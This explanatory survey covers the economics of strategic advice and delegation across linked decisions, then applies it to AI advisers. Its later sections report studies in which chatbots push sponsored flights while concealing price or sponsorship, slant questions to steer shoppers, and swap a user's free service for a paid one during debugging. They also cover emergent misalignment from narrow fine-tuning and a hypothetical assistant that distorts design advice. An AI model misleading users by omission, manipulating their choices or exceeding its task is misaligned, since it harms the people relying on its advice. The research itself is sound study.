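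Dividing decisions between two people raises the question of who should hear the advice. Koessler and Martimort, in *Multidimensional communication mechanisms*, study two decision-makers who each control one decision and consult the same informed party. The adviser can be more or less honest in public than in private, depending on the biases, as in Farrell and Gibbons's model. To avoid the spillover in the example with correlated facts, the colleague who takes the first decision must either already know the first fact or not hear the report on the second.

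Alonso studies issues linked through payoffs. An organisation chooses the levels of two activities, and the best level of each depends on a fact the adviser knows. If the activities are complements, so that more of one makes more of the other worthwhile, letting the adviser choose the level of one improves her advice about the other. The decision-maker expects her to choose a high level, so he raises his own activity, and she has less need to exaggerate. If the activities are substitutes, he lowers his own, which gives her more reason to exaggerate and makes her advice worse.

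He should therefore never divide substitutes in this model. Dividing complements can be best when the conflict is mild, but only if the adviser is inclined to overstate the fact.

### Limits that tie the decisions together

In the arrangements so far, one person has had full control of each decision. A decision-maker can also let the adviser make both decisions, but require her to accept less of what she wants on one to get more on the other.

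In *Optimal delegation with multi-dimensional decisions*, Koessler and Martimort (2012) analyse two decisions that depend on the same fact. They show that if the adviser's biases on the two decisions differ, some form of delegation is always strictly better than none. The decision-maker can use the gap between the two actions to get information from the adviser.

Suppose the fact is uniform between 0 and 1 and her biases are 2 and −1. Without her help, he sets both actions at 1/2 and loses 0.167 in total. If he delegated both decisions fully, he would lose 5. If he let her choose but required the two actions to be equal, her average bias of 1/2 would be just large enough that even a ceiling on her choice would not reduce his loss below 0.167.

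Instead, he can offer her a choice between (0.75, 0.75) and (0.43, 0.07). She would like the first action to be far above the second, so she likes the gap in the second pair, but she also likes the high average of the first pair. She chooses the second pair when the fact is below 1/2 and the first pair when it is above, and she is indifferent at exactly 1/2. His loss falls to 0.073.

To get her to admit that the fact is low, he moves the actions apart in the direction she wants. A gap of *d* lowers his payoff by *d*²/2, while her gain is roughly proportional to *d* when the gap is small. If her biases differ, a small enough gap therefore helps her more than it hurts him. Once she has chosen the second pair, he would rather set both actions at 0.25, so the scheme again depends on his keeping his word.

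According to *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026), Alex Frankel showed in 2016 that when the facts are independent and normally distributed and losses are quadratic, the best rule limits a weighted sum of the actions. In work first circulated in 2022, Andreas Kleiner gave general conditions for the best rule when both the facts and the actions have several dimensions and the decision-maker may use lotteries.

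Suppose the two facts are independent, each with variance 1, and the adviser has a bias of 1 on both issues. The decision-maker loses 2 whether he decides alone or hands over both decisions without limits. If he lets the adviser choose but caps each action at 0.52, he loses 1.29. If he instead requires only that the two actions add up to no more than 0.31, he loses 0.84. This last rule lets her choose a high action where the fact is high, as long as she accepts a lower one on the other issue.

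A quota does the same for yes-or-no decisions. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 how linking many independent decisions with a quota can overcome conflicts of interest. Suppose a professor wants every student admitted to a course, half of all students are suitable, and the decision-maker lets her admit exactly half of a group. If she cares even slightly about suitability, she admits the suitable students first. Mistakes occur only when the number of suitable students in the group differs from the quota. On average, the decision is wrong for 25% of students in a group of 2, 12% in a group of 10 and 4% in a group of 100.

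A quota can also be set at the wrong level. If only 30% of a large group of students are suitable, a quota of half admits unsuitable students equal to 20% of the group. Admitting nobody would be worse, because it would wrongly reject the suitable 30%. McGovern and colleagues report that Ian Ball and Deniz Kattwinkel (2026) bounded both kinds of error and showed that no other way of linking independent decisions gives a better guarantee.

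### When separate rules are safer

All these gains depend on how the facts are related. If the students in a group are either all suitable or all unsuitable, a quota of half is always wrong for half of them, which is no better than guessing. The ceiling on the total has the same weakness. The table shows the decision-maker's loss for the adviser with a bias of 1 on both issues.

| Correlation between the facts | Separate ceilings of 0.52 | Best ceiling on the total | Ceiling of 0.31 on the total |
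|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.39 |

With separate ceilings, the loss depends on how each fact is distributed, not on how the facts are correlated. Linking helps less as the correlation rises, and doesn't help at all when the facts are identical. A decision-maker who wrongly assumes the facts are independent can lose more by linking than with separate ceilings.

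McGovern and colleagues derive a general result from this weakness. Their decision-maker knows the adviser's preferences but not how likely different facts are or how they are correlated. He chooses the rule with the lowest expected loss in the worst case. If the adviser's bias is the same on every issue, the decision-maker can do no better than to apply the best single-issue rule to each issue separately.

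The proof uses a situation in which all the facts are identical. Any rule that links the issues then gives the adviser the same incentives as some rule for a single issue, so it cannot offer a better guarantee. The result also covers biases of equal size in opposite directions. If the adviser has such biases about two identical facts, the decision maker could learn both facts fully by requiring equal actions, but this fails if one fact is high exactly when the other is low.

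The single-issue rule is unusual because it uses lotteries. An adviser who reports a higher fact gets a higher action on average, but also more random variation around it, which makes exaggeration less attractive. With a constant bias of 1/2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the expected loss under the rule is at most 0.167 whatever the facts are, whereas it can reach 0.25 under either full delegation or a fixed action of 1/2. The improvement is much smaller at a bias of 1/4, where the maximum expected loss is 0.059 with the lotteries and 0.0625 under full delegation.

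The disagreement over linking therefore comes mainly from what each model assumes that the decision-maker knows:

| Work | What he knows | What he doesn't know | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankel (2014) | How the facts are distributed | The adviser's preferences | Rankings, budgets or quotas that link the decisions |
| Frankel (2016) | The adviser's preferences, and that the facts are independent and normal | The facts themselves | A limit on a weighted sum of the actions |
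| McGovern and colleagues | The adviser's preferences | How the facts are distributed or related | A separate rule for each decision |

Frankel (2014), like McGovern and colleagues, looks for the best worst-case guarantee, so caution alone doesn't explain why they disagree. A decision-maker who is unsure what the adviser wants can protect himself by making her trade off one decision against another, but that trade may be worthless if he is unsure how the facts are related.

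If the biases are constant, the case for separate rules is also limited to biases of the same size. When the sizes differ, as with the adviser biased only on the first of two issues, McGovern and colleagues say a rule linking the decisions might offer a better guarantee.

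## Advisers who share the goal but weigh the issues differently, 2026

An adviser who wants exactly the same actions as the decision-maker can still have a reason to mislead him if he can take in only part of what she knows. She then has to summarise, and he will make mistakes on whatever the summary leaves out. If they disagree about which mistakes are worst, she may slant the summary to reduce the ones she minds most.

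Lipnowski and Ravid (2026), in *Communicating about Endogenous Issues*, work out which summaries such an adviser can give honestly. In their model, these summaries depend on the adviser's priorities and on how the facts are related, but not on the decision-maker's priorities. Lipnowski and Ravid connect the problem to *Organizations* (1958), in which James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for passing on a conclusion instead of the evidence behind it.

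### One figure for two budgets

In their main example, a firm's owner sets the budgets of two products. A manager knows the ideal budgets, θ₁ and θ₂, measured from their usual levels. The two are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Both people want both budgets to be right. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the errors in the two budgets, the owner's loss is

98*e*₁² + 2*e*₂²,

so he cares mostly about the first product. The manager's loss is

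3*e*₁² + 3*e*₂² + 2*e*₁*e*₂ = 2(*e*₁ + *e*₂)² + (*e*₁ − *e*₂)².

The right-hand side shows that she cares more about the total budget than about the difference between the two budgets. The owner has time for only one figure. If he had time for two, she would tell him both ideal budgets, and neither he nor she would lose anything.

Suppose he asks for the ideal total and splits it equally. If she overstates the total by *x*, her loss is 2*x*² + (θ₁ − θ₂)², which is smallest when *x* = 0, so she is honest. She is also honest if he asks for the ideal difference and keeps the total at its usual level, because overstating the difference by *x* adds *x*² to her loss.

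She is not honest if he asks for the first product's ideal budget, although that is what he most wants to know. He would set the first budget at her figure *m* and leave the second at 0. Her loss would then be smallest at

*m* = θ₁ + θ₂/3.

When the second product needs more money, she inflates the first product's budget to bring the total closer to the ideal. For example, if the ideal budgets are 0 and 3, she reports 1 instead of 0 for the first, which reduces her loss from 27 to 24.

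The owner can allow for this, but then the meaning of the figure changes again. If she reports θ₁ + θ₂/3, his best estimates of the two ideal budgets are 0.9*m* and 0.3*m*, so he now moves both budgets. She responds by giving the second product more weight in her figure. As they keep adjusting to each other, the weight on the second product relative to the first rises from 0 to 1/3, 3/5, 7/9 and so on towards 1, so they end up discussing the total, θ₁ + θ₂.

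Without advice, the owner's expected loss is 100. Hearing either the total or the difference reduces it to 50, because half the variance of each ideal budget remains. The manager's expected loss is 6 without advice, and it falls by 4 if she reports the total and by 2 if she reports the difference.

### The general result

With *n* issues, the facts form a vector θ with mean zero and covariance matrix *V*. The adviser's loss is (*a* − θ)ᵀ*S*(*a* − θ) and the decision-maker's is (*a* − θ)ᵀ*R*(*a* − θ). The diagonal entries of *S* are the adviser's weights on the squared errors, and the off-diagonal entries determine how errors on different issues interact. In the budget example, *S* has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), while *R* has 98 and 2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

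The adviser sends *k* numbers, where *k* is less than *n*. The decision-maker responds with *a* = *Dm*, where *m* is the list of numbers and *D* is a matrix with one column for each number. Each column shows how much each action changes when its number rises by one. He chooses *D* before he hears from her, and he must use all *k* numbers, meaning that *D* has full rank (no column is a linear combination of the others).

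Lipnowski and Ravid divide the decision into *n* weighted sums of the facts that meet two conditions:

- The sums are uncorrelated with one another.
- The adviser's loss is a weighted total of the squared errors on these sums, with no terms that multiply one error by another.

They call such a division the adviser's perspective. One always exists, and it is unique unless she gives two of the sums exactly the same weight. It comes from the eigenvectors of √*V* *S* √*V*. She can honestly report any *k* of the sums, while the decision-maker leaves the others at their average. Every equilibrium of the model leads to the same actions as one of these honest reports.

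The proof is short when the adviser reports one number, *c*₁θ₁ + *c*₂θ₂. The decision-maker sets each action at the best linear estimate of its fact, so his actions move in the proportions *Vc*. His priorities don't matter, because a better estimate of each fact helps him however he weighs the errors. The adviser can choose any point on the line in direction *Vc*, and the point she likes best depends on the facts only through a weighted sum with weights *SVc*. She is honest only if those weights are proportional to *c*.

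In the budget example, *V* is the identity matrix, so (3*c*₁ + *c*₂, *c*₁ + 3*c*₂) must be proportional to (*c*₁, *c*₂). This requires *c*₁² = *c*₂², so only the total and the difference pass the test. If the manager's loss were *e*₁² + *e*₂², any weights would pass, and the manager would honestly report whatever combination the owner expected.

### A school board and a union

Correlated facts can make an honest report harder to recognise. In another example, a school board consults the head of the teachers' union about the curriculum (issue 1) and staffing (issue 2). The ideal decisions are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a positive correlation ρ. The board gives the curriculum a weight of 98 and staffing 2, while the union head gives staffing 100 and the curriculum almost none. The board has time for only one number.

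She can honestly report the ideal staffing decision. The board follows it and sets the curriculum at ρ times her figure, which is its best estimate of the ideal curriculum decision. She gets the staffing she wants, so she has no reason to report anything else.

She can't honestly report the ideal curriculum, because the board would use her answer to set staffing too. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and the ideal decisions are 0 for the curriculum and 1 for staffing. If she reports 2 for the curriculum, the board sets the curriculum at 2 and staffing at 1. She is content, but the board's loss is 392, compared with 2 if she had told the truth.

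The board can still learn about the curriculum if she reports only the part of it that is unrelated to staffing, θ₁ − ρθ₂. The board then leaves staffing at 0 whatever she reports, so she cannot gain by lying. (The similar request in the earlier example of correlated facts failed because that adviser cared equally about both issues.)

If the union head cares a little about the curriculum, the board has to adjust its response slightly to keep her from reporting θ₁ instead. For example, with a weight of 1 on the curriculum and a correlation of 0.5, the board must lower staffing by 0.005 for every unit it raises the curriculum. She cares so much about staffing that even this small change makes her subtract about half the staffing fact from her report.

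The table shows how much each report reduces the board's expected loss, which is 100 without advice.

| Correlation | Gain from the staffing report | Gain from the rest of the curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 98 |
| 0.5 | 26.5 | 73.5 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 81.4 | 18.6 |

The board does better to let the adviser talk about her favourite subject when the correlation is high, because it can infer most of what it wants to know about the curriculum from the ideal staffing decision. It would much rather hear about the rest of the curriculum when the correlation is low.

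### Why a like-minded adviser can be better or worse

A manager with the owner's loss function could honestly report either product's ideal budget. The owner's loss falls by 98 if she reports the first product's budget but by only 2 if she reports the second's. With the original manager, it falls by 50 whichever budget she reports.

A manager who agrees with the owner about everything may still report the second product, odd as that may seem. If the owner treats her figure as the second product's budget, she can't use it to tell him about the first, so all she can do is get the second budget right. Her figure is then about the second product, so he is right to treat it that way.

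The owner values a report at 98 times the share of the variance in θ₁ that it explains, plus 2 times the share of the variance in θ₂. A manager's two possible reports are uncorrelated and together reveal both facts, so for each fact the two shares add up to 1, and the values of the two reports add up to 100. A report that reveals more about the product he cares about most therefore leaves less for the other to reveal.

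| The manager's two possible reports | Owner's gain from the better one | Owner's gain from the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| θ₁ + θ₂ or θ₁ − θ₂ | 50 | 50 |
| 2θ₁ + θ₂ or θ₁ − 2θ₂ | 78.8 | 21.2 |
| θ₁ or θ₂ | 98 | 2 |

Lipnowski and Ravid prove a general version of this. They define when one adviser's perspective is more "synchronized" with the decision-maker's than another's, and show that the more synchronized adviser gives the decision-maker a higher payoff in his best equilibrium and a lower payoff in his worst. This holds whatever weights the decision-maker puts on the issues.

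The trade-off is exact only when the owner can hear about exactly half of the issues. Suppose the firm has a third product, to which the owner and both managers give a weight of 1,000, and the owner still has time for only one figure. Either manager can report the third product's budget, which is worth 1,000 to the owner. In the worst case, he gets 50 from the original manager and 2 from the like-minded one. He would therefore prefer a manager who agrees with him about the most important issue but weighs the minor ones differently.

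Two people share a perspective if they divide the decision into the same issues, even if they rank the importance of those issues differently. If the curriculum and staffing were uncorrelated, the union head and the board would share a perspective, although each cares most about the issue the other cares about least.

The theory doesn't determine which equilibrium people will reach. If they adjusted to each other, as in the budget example, the adviser would end up reporting on the issue he cares about most, unless they started exactly at another equilibrium. A manager with the owner's priorities would then report on the first product, and the owner would get 98. If the manager shared the owner's perspective but cared mostly about the second product, the owner would get 2. If people do adjust this way, the owner should worry less about a like-minded manager than the worst case suggests, and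 more about one who shares his perspective but has the opposite priorities.

### Paying for attention and keeping promises

If the owner can make time for a second figure, he may hear fewer figures from a like-minded manager than from the original one. Suppose hearing each figure takes time worth 25 to him. With the original manager he should hear both, for a net gain of 50. With a like-minded manager who will report the first product, he should hear only that figure, for a net gain of 73.

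If he expects the worst equilibrium, he should hear both figures or neither. The first figure from the like-minded manager would be worth only 2, but the second would be worth 98. The average value of a figure is 50 with any manager, so he should hear both if each figure costs less than 50 and neither if each costs more.

He can also gain by committing in advance. If he could promise to apply the manager's figure only to the first product, she would still report θ₁ + θ₂/3, and he would gain 87.1. He can gain more by promising to cut the second budget by a third of whatever he adds to the first. When the second product needs more money, she wants a higher total, which is a reason to raise her figure, and a smaller gap between the two budgets, which is a reason to lower it. At a rate of one third these reasons cancel, so she reports exactly θ₁ and he gains 97.8.

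He would be tempted to break either promise. For example, after hearing θ₁ + θ₂/3, he could raise his gain from 87.1 to 88.4 by using that figure for both budgets. If she expects him to do so, they go back to adjusting to each other, and he ends up with 50. Lipnowski and Ravid show that the decision-maker gains from commitment for almost all pairs of loss matrices. The adviser gains nothing from commitment except the power to choose her favourite equilibrium.

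### When both sides have identical payoffs

Bizzotto and Hancart study the case where the adviser and the decision-maker have the same payoffs, and the adviser must condense several facts into a one-number score. They find that even then, the two can do worse than if the adviser could commit to a scoring rule, as when the like-minded manager reports the second product.

They show that when the facts are normally distributed, the linear scores possible in equilibrium are the best and the worst ones. This result matches the 98 and 2 in the budget example, but it does not carry over to advisers with different priorities. The original manager's total and difference are the best and worst figures for her, but both are middling for the owner.

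Bizzotto and Hancart also find that with squared losses, any equilibrium score is either linear in the facts or discrete, like a grade. Lipnowski and Ravid exclude discrete scores by assuming a linear response. For example, if the facts are normally distributed, in one equilibrium the manager says only whether the ideal total is above or below its usual level. The owner then raises or lowers each budget by 0.56, and his loss falls by 32 instead of 50. Sarıtaş and colleagues note that several coarse equilibria can exist alongside linear ones when there is more than one issue.

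### How much depends on the linear response

Sending a single number limits what the manager can convey only because the owner's response is linear. Otherwise, the manager could report budgets of 37 and 52 as 3752, and an owner who knew the code would learn both. The manager would have no reason to lie, since they agree on the ideal budgets. With a linear response, the owner can only scale the manager's number up or down, which rules out such codes. The model therefore suits a decision-maker who can grasp a total or a comparison but has no time to decode a more complicated message.

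*Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2020) limits communication differently, by restricting how many different messages an adviser can send. It also lets her commit to how she will use them. In Lipnowski and Ravid's model, she can choose from infinitely many messages, but the numbers she sends can move the actions in only *k* independent directions.

Even if the decision-maker could respond in any way, a linear response would still be best when the facts are normally distributed, or more generally elliptically distributed, but it may not be with other distributions. If small ideal budgets are much more common than large ones, an owner who is told of a large gap would expect a high total, and the manager would misstate the gap for that reason, much as an adviser with equal biases would. An owner limited to linear responses would miss this pattern because the gap and the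 total are uncorrelated, so the manager would stay honest.

Requiring the decision-maker to use all *k* numbers rules out babbling in any of them. Lipnowski and Ravid consider babbling fragile in this setting. If the adviser saw any chance that he had to use every number, she would put information in all of them, and he would want to use it.

The adviser also can't change what her message is about. If the owner expects to hear the total, the manager can't warn him that the split matters more this year, because he will read any number she sends as a total.

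Finally, the result requires the two to agree on the ideal actions. When Lipnowski and Ravid add a bias like that in the earlier models, the adviser can report only issues on which she has no bias. A manager who wants both budgets higher by 1 can still report the difference but not the total. If she wants only the first budget higher, she can report neither, and no equilibrium with a linear response exists. They find that this happens for most loss matrices, so even a small bias can rule out every exact summary, although coarser reports may still be possible.

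## AI advisers and biases that reach other matters, 2023 to 2026

In a hypothetical example, a company asks an AI assistant how to design new software, and it also has to choose a cloud provider to run it. The assistant favours provider A. The software could use small functions, which A hosts especially well, or containers, which run equally well anywhere. The company will choose A with probability 80% if it believes functions are the better design, and 30% if it believes containers are better.

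Suppose the assistant gets 1 point if the company chooses A and 0.4 points for recommending the right design. When containers are better, recommending functions loses 0.4 points but gains 0.5 by making the company more likely to choose A, so the assistant always recommends functions. It does this even though it has no preference between the designs and the company hasn't asked it about A. If A hosted functions only slightly better, so that the probabilities of the company choosing A were 50% and 30%, lying would gain 0.2 points, less than the 0.4 it loses, and the assistant would be honest.

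This is an information spillover of the kind Levy and Razin described. In their model, the decision-maker knows the adviser's bias and ignores her advice. But a company that doesn't know about the assistant's bias will follow its advice and choose the wrong design whenever containers are better.

A bias towards provider A could also affect the advice on design by other routes. One way to tell these routes apart is to consider what the advice would be if A hosted both designs equally well, because the design would then have no bearing on the choice of provider.

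| Source of the problem | If the design no longer bears on the provider |
|---|---|
| The assistant's objective rewards the choice of A | The advice on design becomes honest |
| The assistant has instructions to promote A | It may still mention A, but need not distort the advice |
| Training to favour A has changed its behaviour generally | The advice may still be bad |
| The user has noticed the bias towards A | The advice may be honest, but the user still discounts it |

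Only the first row matches Levy and Razin's mechanism. A direct test would keep the assistant's objective fixed and vary how strongly one matter bears on the other. None of the experiments on these four routes does this or tests advice on correlated issues.

### Language models in the adviser's role

In *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues had eight large language models play the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's game. Each model received the state, its own bias and the payoff rule, then wrote a short message. The decision-maker was a statistical procedure that had learned how the messages related to the state. The experiment used five biases between 0 and 0.12 and produced 39,569 messages.

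The models usually reported the state plus their bias, instead of sending the coarse reports that the theory predicts. With a state of 0.40 and a bias of 0.12, for example, a model would report 0.52, and a decision-maker who knew the pattern could subtract 0.12 to learn the state exactly. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of the state plus the bias.

The table compares how much the messages revealed with the most that an equilibrium allows. The measure is 0% if a message reveals nothing about where the state lies on a scale of 20 equal parts, and 100% if it identifies the right part. The averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B because 16% of its messages broke the required format.

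| Bias | Most intervals possible in equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 53% | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 33% | 91% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 22% | 85% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 18% | 82% |

A strategic adviser would exaggerate further, but the models did not. They behaved almost the same whether the researchers told them to maximise their own payoff or stressed honesty.

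Some of the models did better when the researchers told them how many intervals the equilibrium has. Four of the eight were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. With this hint, 20% to 99% of these models' messages contained a correct interval, depending on the model and the bias. Messages from the other four almost never did. The reasoning models may have reproduced the formula from their training data instead of deriving it, since it is a standard formula.

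Vagueness also wouldn't have helped the adviser in this experiment. At a bias of 0.12, the adviser's expected loss is 0.050 in the two-interval equilibrium, but only 0.014 if it announces the state plus the bias, because the statistical decision-maker has learned to correct for the exaggeration. Hasani Balyani and colleagues accept that their results don't show what the models would do where vagueness benefits the adviser. A user who took the numbers at face value, unlike this decision-maker, would respond to the same exaggeration with exactly the action that maximizes the model's payoff.

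The game has only one issue, so it can't show whether a model would distort its answers on a related one. If a model applied the same rule to each issue separately, adding only its bias on that issue, it would report truthfully wherever it had no bias. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5 and a bias of 10 on the first issue only, a strategic adviser overstates the second fact by 4, while this model would report it truthfully. A decision-maker who knew the model's rule would learn both facts.

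A spillover would ruin a model's advice only if the model's answer on one matter depended on what the user would infer from it about another. Participants in Vespa and Wilson's experiment rarely used information from one issue to improve their choice on the other. This is weak evidence about language models, because some of them could give equilibrium intervals after a single hint.

### Instructions to favour a sponsor

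Companies have begun to put advertising into chatbots, which gives researchers a practical reason to test biased advice. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants for a company that earns commission from certain airlines. Their standing instructions encouraged them to favour those airlines but didn't require it. When a user asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and a similar one at little more than half the price. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

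In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on twelve models, most of them not in the original test, and found rates from 17% to 81%. Their first attempt showed how fragile such figures are. The model that graded the answers ran out of space before giving a verdict, and the measured rate was 4.7% when they had expected about 65%.

These rates concern the sponsored choice itself. Other parts of the two studies show what happened to the information and help around it.

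When a user asked to book with an airline that wasn't a sponsor, every model brought up a sponsored flight at least some of the time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the cost, duration or stopovers of either flight, but the models misled by omission. When they brought up a sponsored flight, they concealed its price 21% of the time and its sponsorship 65% of the time, on average.

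Leaving out the price partly resembles a spillover, because the model withholds a fact to influence a choice. But the user needs the price only to choose a flight, so there is no second decision for the bias to distort, as there is when a company has to choose both a design and a provider.

In another test, by Wu and colleagues, users asked for help with a maths problem while the model had instructions to promote study services. All the models tried to solve the problem, and most then added an advertisement. In Maier and colleagues' version, the share of answers that added an advertisement to the help ranged from 1% to 100%, depending on the model.

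The models also didn't behave much like advisers trying to maximise the company's profit. Wu and colleagues varied the commission from 1% to 20% and the user's wealth from $400 to $200,000. Most models responded to how much the more expensive flight would hurt the user, but they responded less consistently to the commission. Some recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could not raise the rate much. Still, the results fit a model that follows a suggestion to promote certain airlines at least as well as they fit one that considers how much each sale would earn.

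Instructions to advertise may also make a model slightly worse at tasks unrelated to the advertising. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that telling models to serve advertisements lowered their performance by roughly 2% on certain standard tests. This looks more like distraction than strategy, because a wrong answer on a general test doesn't help to sell anything.

### A slanted question

A sponsor can also influence a recommendation through the questions the assistant asks. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, separated asking from recommending. One model asked a simulated shopper which of two product features mattered more. A separate recommender, which had no information about the sponsor, used the answer to choose between two products.

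In one example, the shopper is choosing between two pairs of headphones with these scores out of 10:

| | First feature | Comfort | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones A | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Headphones B | 4 | 10 | 6 |

An assistant that works for the maker of B asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. If the shopper gives the first feature 68% of the weight, comfort 22% and battery life 10%, the honest answer is comfort, and the recommender picks B. On Li's scale, B is worth 0.525 to this shopper and A would have been worth 0.760, so the recommendation is the worse one for the shopper even though neither the shopper nor the assistant said anything false.

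Li ran 40 cases with three sets of instructions for the model that asked the question:

| Instructions | Sponsor's product chosen |
|---|---|
| Ask about a useful trade-off | 40% |
| The platform benefits from one product, but stay helpful | 40% |
| Ask about the sponsor's strongest feature and leave out the rival's | 70% |

Compared with a neutral question, the explicit instruction made the shopper worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. The same thing happened when Li replaced the recommender with a simple program that applied Bayes' rule to the shopper's answer.

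As in the cloud example, the bias works through a related matter on which the user is honest and the recommender is neutral. But this case differs from the theory in two ways. First, the strategy came from Li's instructions, and the milder instruction, which left the decision to the model, had no effect. Second, the recommender took the question at face value, whereas a decision-maker in Levy and Razin's model would know about the sponsor and consider why the assistant had brought up comfort.

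Li also stresses that the shoppers and their payoffs were invented, and that the product categories all shared one template. For evidence from real people, he cites two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants. More people chose sponsored e-books when an AI system actively persuaded them than when the books were placed in search results. Those experiments also concern only advice about the sponsored product.

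### Preferences without a sponsor

A model can favour certain cloud services without being told to. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) sent coding requests to seven models that newer versions have since replaced. The requests covered 30 kinds of software that rely on outside services, such as speech recognition. The researchers scored how unevenly each model used the available providers, from 0 for equal use to nearly 1 when one provider gets almost everything. The median score was 0.80, and the models mostly favoured Google and Amazon.

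For speech recognition, 98.6% of DeepSeek-V2.5's answers used Google's services. DeepSeek's commercial interest is an unlikely explanation, because it competes with Google. Google's services may be common in the code the model learned from.

The models also sometimes switched providers when the user had asked for help with something else. The study began when one of its authors asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug a program that used Dragonfly, a free service for speech recognition. The model rewrote the program to use Google's paid service. GPT-3.5, given the same request, fixed the bug and kept Dragonfly.

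Of the evidence on sponsors and providers, this looks most like the hypothetical assistant, since a preference about providers affected an answer about something else. But Gemini replaced the provider directly, in code that the user could check. The hypothetical assistant leaves the choice of provider to the company and slants its design advice so that the company will choose A. Researchers could test for such slanting by asking models for design advice without mentioning any provider, and checking whether the advice tends to suit the services the models favour.

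### Narrow training that spreads

A company might also build the bias into the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a limited set of examples. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, credit Betley and colleagues (2025) with first showing that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated areas. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

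Researchers disagree about how common this effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only 2 of the 12 open models they tested showed it consistently when they repeated the training. Larger models were more susceptible. The effect appeared after the model had almost finished learning the narrow task, so they think good training practice can prevent it. In a second set of tests with medical data, stopping training early prevented the spread to untruthful answers in 67% of cases.

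*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families, model sizes and fine-tuning methods. Some of the disagreement may come from measurement. The same paper cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially with the judge or threshold used to score the same answers, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

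The cause is also in dispute. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* lists three kinds of explanation: the training strengthens a badly behaved "persona" already in the model, the model learns the intent implied by the examples, or the effect comes from the training process itself. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage is broad but uneven across questions. Using the model's internal activity on the same questions before fine-tuning, they could partly predict which answers would get worse.

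None of these explanations requires the model to gain anything from its bad answers. A model trained on insecure code may also give bad answers on subjects unrelated to code, where a strategic adviser would be honest. In the cloud example, choosing the provider before asking about the design would remove a strategic adviser's reason to lie, but would not correct this kind of fault.

Schreiber and Goldstein trained their models on insecure code and medical data, so it is unknown whether the effects of training a model to favour a sponsor would spread in the same way. They found that it was harder to get the intended learning without the side effects when the subject of the training was close in meaning to the subject of the test. This is a reason for concern because advice on software design is close to advice on cloud providers.

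### Trust that carries over between tasks

Even if the assistant's advice on design is honest, the company may doubt that it is. Users of an AI system are usually unsure how reliable it is, and they may judge its answers on one task by how it did on another.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested this on 240 people. Each participant worked with one simulated AI system on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, and decided 30 times whether to accept its output. The researchers wrote the outputs beforehand so that the system had a fixed accuracy on each task.

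Participants carried part of their belief about the system's accuracy from one task to the next, for example from grammar to travel. If one person's estimate was 10 points higher than another's at the end of a task, it was 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Participants then corrected their beliefs in the right direction, but at only about half the speed that Bayes' rule prescribes, so mistaken first impressions lasted longer.

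Biswas and colleagues argue that rational users would reset their beliefs for each task. That seems too strict, because some carry-over is sensible if systems that are good at grammar also tend to be good at planning travel. A harder problem is that accuracy on one task is weak evidence of motives on another. An assistant can be excellent at grammar, where it has no bias, and still steer a company towards provider A.

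The experiment concerned accuracy, and none of the three tasks gave the system a reason to mislead. Earlier work that Biswas and colleagues summarise suggests that distrust can also spread from one system to others. Richardson and colleagues found that after one algorithm performed poorly, people were less willing to use unrelated ones. Manoli and colleagues found that after seeing one AI system behave harmfully, people extended their distrust to AI systems in general, more strongly than they did with human agents.

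In the cloud example, a company that catches the assistant favouring A should doubt its advice on design, because the design bears on the choice of provider. If it also stops trusting the assistant's grammar corrections, it loses useful help for no good reason. A company can also make the opposite mistake, trusting the assistant on the choice of provider because it has relied on it for routine work. Companies are slower to learn from that mistake than participants in the experiment, who could learn from each task. A company that builds its software with functions may never find out whether containers would have been better.

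## Ways of consulting AI systems on linked decisions, 2023 to 2026

A company that suspects its assistant of favouring provider A can ask the assistant to rank options instead of rating them, consult a second system with a different bias, ask about each decision separately, or find out what the assistant favours and allow for it. The theory supports each method, but its assumptions about the adviser may be false for an AI system.

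### Does a model have an aim?

In the theory, the adviser has fixed preferences and works out how the decision-maker will interpret her message. These assumptions may not hold for a language model.

Researchers disagree about how stable models' preferences are. Mazeika and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models have coherent values, and that larger models are more coherent. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), 97% of the answers their method produced stayed consistent when they reversed the order of two options. But Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, found significant incoherence even in the most capable models, though less when the models had time to reason. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* argues that a model's preferences also change with the setting in which a company deploys it.

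Models also show little sign of anticipating the decision-maker's response. The models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested mostly added their bias to the fact, which gained them nothing because the decision-maker had learned to subtract it.

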